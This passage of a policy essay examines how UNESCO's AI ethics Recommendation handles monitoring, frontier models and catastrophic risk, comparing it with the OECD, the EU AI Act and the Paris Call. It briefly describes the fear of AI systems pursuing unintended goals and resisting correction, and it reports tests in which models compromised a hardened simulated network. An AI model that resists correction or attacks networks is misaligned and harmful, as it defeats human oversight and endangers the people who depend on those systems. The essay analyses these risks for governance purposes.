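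UNESCO replies that the RAM is a diagnosis. UNESCO writes in the methodology that the aim is "not to rank countries against each other" but to encourage dialogue and the exchange of good practices. This is a good answer to anyone who wants a ranking. Poor countries would rank near the bottom because they lack electricity or broadband, regardless of their governments' views on ethics, and ministries might become less frank about their problems. But a country can be measured against its own past without being ranked, and UNESCO makes this possible by allowing repeat assessments. The first assessment gives a baseline, and only a second with the same questions could show what had changed.

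The diagnosis argument also limits what UNESCO can claim from its numbers. The UNESCO *Snapshot* for 2024 reports that the organisation helped 60 member states integrate the Recommendation's principles into national laws and policies. This figure counts the governments that received help, so it doesn't show how many passed a law, let alone how many have agencies that behave differently.

Some of UNESCO's other work does look at practice, though in companies. Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO, Thomson Reuters Foundation Publish New Report Highlighting Gaps in AI Governance* (2026) describes a March 2026 study that found significant gaps in how companies manage AI and warned that they were adopting it faster than they were building safeguards. The finding suggests that the Recommendation's principles are far from universal practice more than four years after its adoption, but it does not show whether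 companies would have managed AI worse without them.

Another problem is deciding what would count as success. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026), accepted for the proceedings of the ICEGOV 2026 conference, looks for an answer in 13 documents that international bodies issued between 2018 and 2025, including the Recommendation, the OECD AI Principles and the EU AI Act. A legal researcher coded six by hand, noting each important concept. The team then ran a topic model, a program that groups sentences by the words they share, on all 13, and experts labelled the groups. Combining the two methods gave 157 distinct concepts, which the team sorted into ten themes.

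Eighteen of the 75 concepts that the researcher found by hand appeared in all six documents. The texts also share terms such as "trustworthy" AI, but Golpayegani and colleagues argue that different institutions attach different values to the same words. They found a "regulatory turn" in the EU, where later documents deal more with compliance and risk management and less with ethical principles. They also report a persistent gap between high-level values and their application, and recommend turning principles into technical standards and benchmarks.

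Eight of the 13 documents come from the EU, so the study is better evidence about European policy than about UNESCO's. It analyses only texts, so it does not show whether any government carried them out. The study is relevant to the earlier step of deciding what to measure. The international texts have not settled this, so two assessors who agreed that AI in a country should be "trustworthy" could still disagree about whether it was.

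### UNESCO's capacity to monitor results

Even with better indicators, UNESCO would need staff and systems to use them. *Review of management and administration* (Goitsemang, 2026) reports the results of a 2025 examination of UNESCO's management by the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, an independent oversight body that interviewed 149 people and surveyed staff and member states. The review covers the whole organisation rather than its AI work, but the RAM depends on the same field offices and project funding.

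The inspector found progress in evaluation. UNESCO had recruited five regional evaluation specialists in 2024, and its annual synthesis covered 52 evaluations that year, up from 26 the year before. But managers did not consistently use the findings to design programmes or allocate money. Project managers ran most of the evaluations that individual sectors and field offices commissioned, which created a potential conflict of interest. UNESCO kept those evaluations on its internal network, so outsiders cannot read any that may concern the RAM.

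Monitoring was even weaker. Goitsemang describes it as underfunded and finds that more than half of field offices lacked programme capacity in monitoring and fundraising. UNESCO reports on its strategic results only once every four years, and its 2024 report was an internal assessment that relied on self-reporting and weak indicators of outcomes. Donors tightly earmarked around 85% of voluntary contributions. This probably makes it easier to fund a new country assessment, which a donor can name and count, than a review five years later of what the assessment achieved.

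UNESCO has accepted much of the criticism. According to the Joint Inspection Unit, the Executive Board welcomed the review and asked for a digital platform to track its decisions and those of the General Conference, with regular progress reports. UNESCO was also introducing outcome indicators in its programme for 2026 onwards. These steps could improve UNESCO's knowledge of its own projects, but it still relies largely on what member states tell it to know whether they apply a recommendation.

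### How the OECD tracks its own principles

The OECD's main tool is a public database, the OECD.AI Policy Navigator, which holds AI policies from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. National contact points add entries and OECD analysts update them. Anyone can look up what a government has adopted without waiting for a report every four years. In its RAM guidance, UNESCO refers assessors to this database for answers to questions about national policy.

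The OECD also reviews individual countries. For Germany, it made comparisons with other countries, analysed data and interviewed a wide range of people about progress on the national AI strategy. Its recommendations included a clearer vision from the top of government and a central team to support regulatory experiments. The review drew on a research programme financed by the German government, so the independence of the OECD's evidence can also be questioned.

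The OECD's system is easier to search and more up to date than UNESCO's. UNESCO's assessments cover matters such as language, gender and access to electricity in more depth, and reach many countries that have not endorsed the OECD AI Principles. Neither the OECD's policy database nor UNESCO's readiness questionnaire can establish whether rules are followed in practice. A database entry for a new rule on government algorithms is evidence that the rule exists, but finding out whether a welfare office follows it requires examining the office's decisions.

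## How the Recommendation deals with frontier AI and catastrophic risk

The Recommendation does not use the terms "catastrophic", "extinction", "general intelligence" or "loss of control". "Existential" appears once, in paragraph 17, which calls the environment and ecosystems "the existential necessity" for humanity and other living beings. Paragraph 2 discusses the long term, but it is about how AI might challenge people's sense of their own experience, agency and worth. Paragraph 129 calls for research into the effects of long-term interaction with AI systems, especially on children and young people.

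A general rule on dangerous systems applies to a dangerous frontier model whether or not the drafters foresaw one, so searching the Recommendation for particular words cannot settle the criticism. Paragraph 1 also extends the text to the "known and unknown impacts" of AI.

### The clauses on safety and control

Paragraph 26 calls for "final human determination" where a decision could kill people or would be hard to reverse. If an AI system recommended cutting off a region's electricity, for example, an engineer would have to approve it. The clause offers less protection against disasters that do not result from an official's decision, such as an attack on the grid by a criminal using an AI model.

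Paragraph 36 has a similar gap because it treats giving up control as a choice, with humans deciding whether to cede control to AI "in limited contexts". People who worry about catastrophic risk mostly fear losing control without choosing to, for instance because a system pursues a goal its developers did not intend and resists correction. Paragraph 14 comes closer to addressing this fear, since it rules out harming or subordinating any "human being or human community" at any stage of a system's life, but it gives no method for preventing either.

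Under paragraph 25, any possible harm to people or to "society at large" should lead to a risk assessment and to measures that preclude the harm. This is probably the broadest safety clause in the text, and it clearly covers catastrophes. Paragraph 27 adds that unwanted harms and vulnerabilities to attack should be prevented and eliminated. Its only specific suggestion is to develop privacy-protective ways of sharing data, so that developers can train and validate models better. That would help with a medical system that misreads scans because its training data were poor, but not with a model that can break into networks, where the danger comes from the model's capability rather than from errors.

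The Recommendation asks governments to work with researchers to "investigate, prevent and mitigate any potentially malicious uses" (paragraph 55). It gives governments and international organisations the leading role in AI safety, calls for testable safety standards, and asks governments and companies to keep supporting research into safety and security risks (paragraph 64). The requests for standards and research fit frontier AI well, but paragraph 64 sets no level of risk at which anyone should stop a project.

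Paragraph 8(c) lists safeguarding "the interests of present and future generations" as an objective. Human extinction would be the most complete failure to meet this objective, but no later paragraph mentions future generations or applies the objective to catastrophic risk.

### What the drafts contained

UNESCO was aware of fears about uncontrollable AI before drafting of the Recommendation began. In September 2018, it held a round table led by Peter-Paul Verbeek, a philosopher and member of its advisory commission COMEST. UN News (2018) noted in its report on the event that some legislators and technologists feared "general AI" could become superintelligent and escape human control.

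COMEST's 2019 preliminary study did not emphasise safety. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), a working document for the expert group, lists twelve general principles from the study, including autonomy, transparency and sustainability but not safety. It adds safety and security under "other relevant principles" and credits them to other organisations.

COMEST wanted human control of AI "at all times". UNESCO's staff questioned this in the working document, noting that constant control might be impossible and could sometimes be detrimental. They also cited COMEST's 2017 report on robots, which suggested an off switch as one means of control. The final Recommendation has no provision on switching off a system that misbehaves.

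The expert group raised catastrophic risk in paragraph 40 of UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), dated 15 May, which called for continuous research into the risks of different approaches to "long-term AI" in order "to avoid catastrophic harms". UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 7 September, contains neither phrase. Other safety provisions became stronger during those months and the following year.

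| Subject | May 2020 draft | September 2020 draft | Adopted text, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | On "long-term AI", to avoid catastrophic harms | On safety and security risks of AI technologies | The same, with companies also asked to support it |
| Testable standards | For transparency | For safety and transparency | For safety and transparency |
| Decisions reserved for humans | No specific kind | Life-and-death decisions | Life-and-death decisions and those hard to reverse |
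| Testing before release | No specific clause | No specific clause | For systems identified as potential risks to human rights |
| Weapons | No mention | "Weaponization" among the ethical issues | "Security and policing" and "dual use" instead |
| International legal framework | States should consider one | States should develop one | No such clause |

The experts removed the reference to catastrophic harms before the draft went to governments for comment, so the member states did not remove it during negotiations. Before the experts made the change, a public consultation had received more than 800 online responses and involved about 1,000 people in meetings and workshops. It produced over 50,000 comments, some of which may have prompted the removal.

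The drafts contain no explanation for the change. One reason may be that both 2020 drafts limited the text to features of AI "on which there is large international consensus", and there was no such consensus on long-term risk. The experts may also have thought that research on the risks of "AI technologies" in general would include long-term risks. The new wording is broader, but governments can no longer tell from it which harms the research should try to prevent.

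Governments probably had more to do with the changes on weapons. The September draft they received still included "weaponization". UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which records the state of the negotiations on 25 June, has "security and policing" and "dual use" instead. It also contains the new limit to UNESCO's mandate and a new aim, to stimulate "the peaceful use of AI systems".

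Critics can fairly claim that UNESCO's experts raised catastrophic risk and then dropped it, although the passage they dropped was a single sentence that asked only for research. The later clauses on pre-release testing and irreversible decisions would probably do more to prevent a catastrophe if governments carried them out.

### Example: a model that can break into hardened networks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* in December 2026. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that is hardened against attack and has no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it unaided in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models'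 safeguards, there were no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result shows a serious capability, but it does not show that the models would defeat an alert security team.

Suppose a developer discovers the same ability in a new model a month before release. Criminals could use it against hospitals or power companies, so the risk assessment in paragraph 25 of the Recommendation applies. Paragraph 51 also applies if someone has identified the model as a potential risk to human rights, which seems reasonable because an attack on a hospital could kill patients. The developer should then test the model broadly before putting it on the market. Paragraph 43 supports audits and protection for whistle-blowers, which would matter if managers wanted to hide the results.

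The developer has already done the testing, though, and the Recommendation gives little guidance on what should follow. Paragraph 25 calls for measures to preclude the harm but leaves the developer to decide whether that means delaying release, limiting access to vetted customers or adding a filter. No clause calls on the company to notify a government. Under paragraph 26, the company's own chief executive could make the "final human determination" to release, despite having a commercial interest in doing so.

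Under the Recommendation, governments have more to do. They should already have a procedure for impact assessments (paragraph 53), arrangements with researchers to prevent malicious use (paragraph 55) and work under way on safety standards (paragraph 64). These preparations would let a government act quickly instead of improvising, but the Recommendation is voluntary and gives nobody the power to compel governments to follow it. OpenAI is based in the United States, which is leaving UNESCO.

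The EU AI Act is much more specific. It has a category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their most advanced capabilities could seriously harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. Under Article 55, it must also:

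- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, list offensive cyber capabilities and problems of human control among the risks to consider. The Act does not forbid releasing a model above a given level of hacking ability, but the Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can impose fines.

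The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act that the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, agree to assess risks such as cyber offence and loss of control, and to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Each developer still sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but must write them down and show them to a regulator. However, the Act largely exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market, so a company that kept its model for internal research could avoid most of these duties.

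The OECD AI Principles fall between the two in precision. Since the 2024 revision, principle 1.4 has called for mechanisms so that people can override, repair or safely decommission systems that risk "undue harm" or show "undesired behaviour". It also covers foreseeable misuse, which includes a criminal's use of the model in this example. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could comply by cutting off an abusive customer or taking the model offline. If the developer published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, it could not recall them. A developer that took the OECD wording seriously would have to consider this before release. The Recommendation contains nothing as direct, although a company could reach the same conclusion from paragraph 25.

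### Criticism by name and criticism by inference

Few published critics fault UNESCO by name for neglecting catastrophic risk. Kaushik's early review dealt with vague wording and the courts. Global Partners Digital came closest with its criticism of the rule on life-and-death decisions, but its concern was human rights. The argument that the Recommendation neglects catastrophic risk therefore rests mainly on inference from its text and drafts. This does not weaken the argument, but UNESCO has had little occasion to answer it directly, and most of the available replies come from statements made for other purposes.

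UNESCO's most relevant statement is a press release of 30 March 2023, in which it called on all governments to implement the Recommendation immediately and maintained that the Recommendation already provided the necessary safeguards. The press release began by referring to *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published earlier that month by the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology. The letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation.

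The press release is good evidence that UNESCO thought general clauses were enough, but it is less good as an answer to the letter. The problems it listed were discrimination, stereotyping, disinformation, privacy, data protection, and human and environmental rights. It did not endorse a pause or discuss loss of control, and implementing the Recommendation would not have required any laboratory to stop training a model. In the network example, the general clauses also cover the danger but leave the decision to release with the developer.

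### The age of the text and UNESCO's mandate

The Recommendation's age is a partial excuse, because governments adopted it a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT and could not have foreseen a model that breaks into a hardened network for $168. But the general worry was already familiar, as the 2018 round table and the May 2020 draft show.

In the April 2020 working document, UNESCO's staff wanted a text flexible enough to accommodate new risks, and expected regular national reports to reveal "emerging risks and new principles" as AI developed. This design was sensible because governments could have used their reports to point out that the text lacked anything on dangerous capabilities. But it depends on somebody collecting the reports and acting on them, and no overview of the first round is readily available. The Recommendation also has no clause providing for its own revision, whereas the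 OECD has already revised its older AI principles.

A better defence is that security lies outside UNESCO's mandate, as most delegations held in 2021. That would be a good reason for UNESCO not to inspect military AI.

The defence is weaker for civilian frontier models. Science is one of UNESCO's central fields, and the ethics of science has long included the question of whether researchers should build or publish something dangerous. The governments that wrote the mandate clause also kept "dual use" among the ethical issues and asked for research on safety and security risks. If the mandate allows that research, it presumably also allows advice on what a developer should do with an alarming result.

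### Present harms and future ones

Others would defend the Recommendation's priorities on the merits. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who wrote a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, published a reply to the pause letter on 31 March 2023. They argued that the letter dwelt on hypothetical dangers and ignored harms that AI companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. Their priorities are close to the Recommendation's, although they were not defending UNESCO. The Recommendation says much more about discrimination, labour and market power than about extreme risks.

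The argument carries weight for many of UNESCO's members. A government with no data protection regulator and no frontier developer in its country can do more about a biased welfare system than about a model being trained in California. UNESCO's resources are also limited, so advisers who work on one problem have less time for others.

But reducing present harms and preventing future ones often require the same measures. Independent testing, incident reports and protection for whistle-blowers help expose both a discriminatory model and one that can attack a hospital. A country can be a victim of such an attack without hosting a frontier developer, and poorer countries may have fewer people to defend their networks. The distinction between present and future harms has also become less clear since 2023. The UK AI Security Institute has now measured the ability of AI models to break into a hardened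 network unaided, so this danger is no longer hypothetical.

### Other bodies that have taken up these risks

Governments and companies are now discussing frontier AI mainly outside UNESCO. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents.

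The Paris Call is more useful than the Recommendation to the developer in the network example in one respect, because an alert would reach others who could prepare. But it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. It has the weaknesses of a voluntary text and lacks UNESCO's near-universal membership.

Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). In 2021 UNESCO's members called for independent oversight of personal data, among other things, but did not set up an international body to oversee AI developers. In paragraph 137 of the Recommendation, UNESCO undertakes to work with other UN bodies while respecting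 their mandates, so it could contribute to such a framework without running it. The September 2020 draft had asked states to develop an international legal framework for cooperation on AI, but governments left that request out of the final text they adopted.
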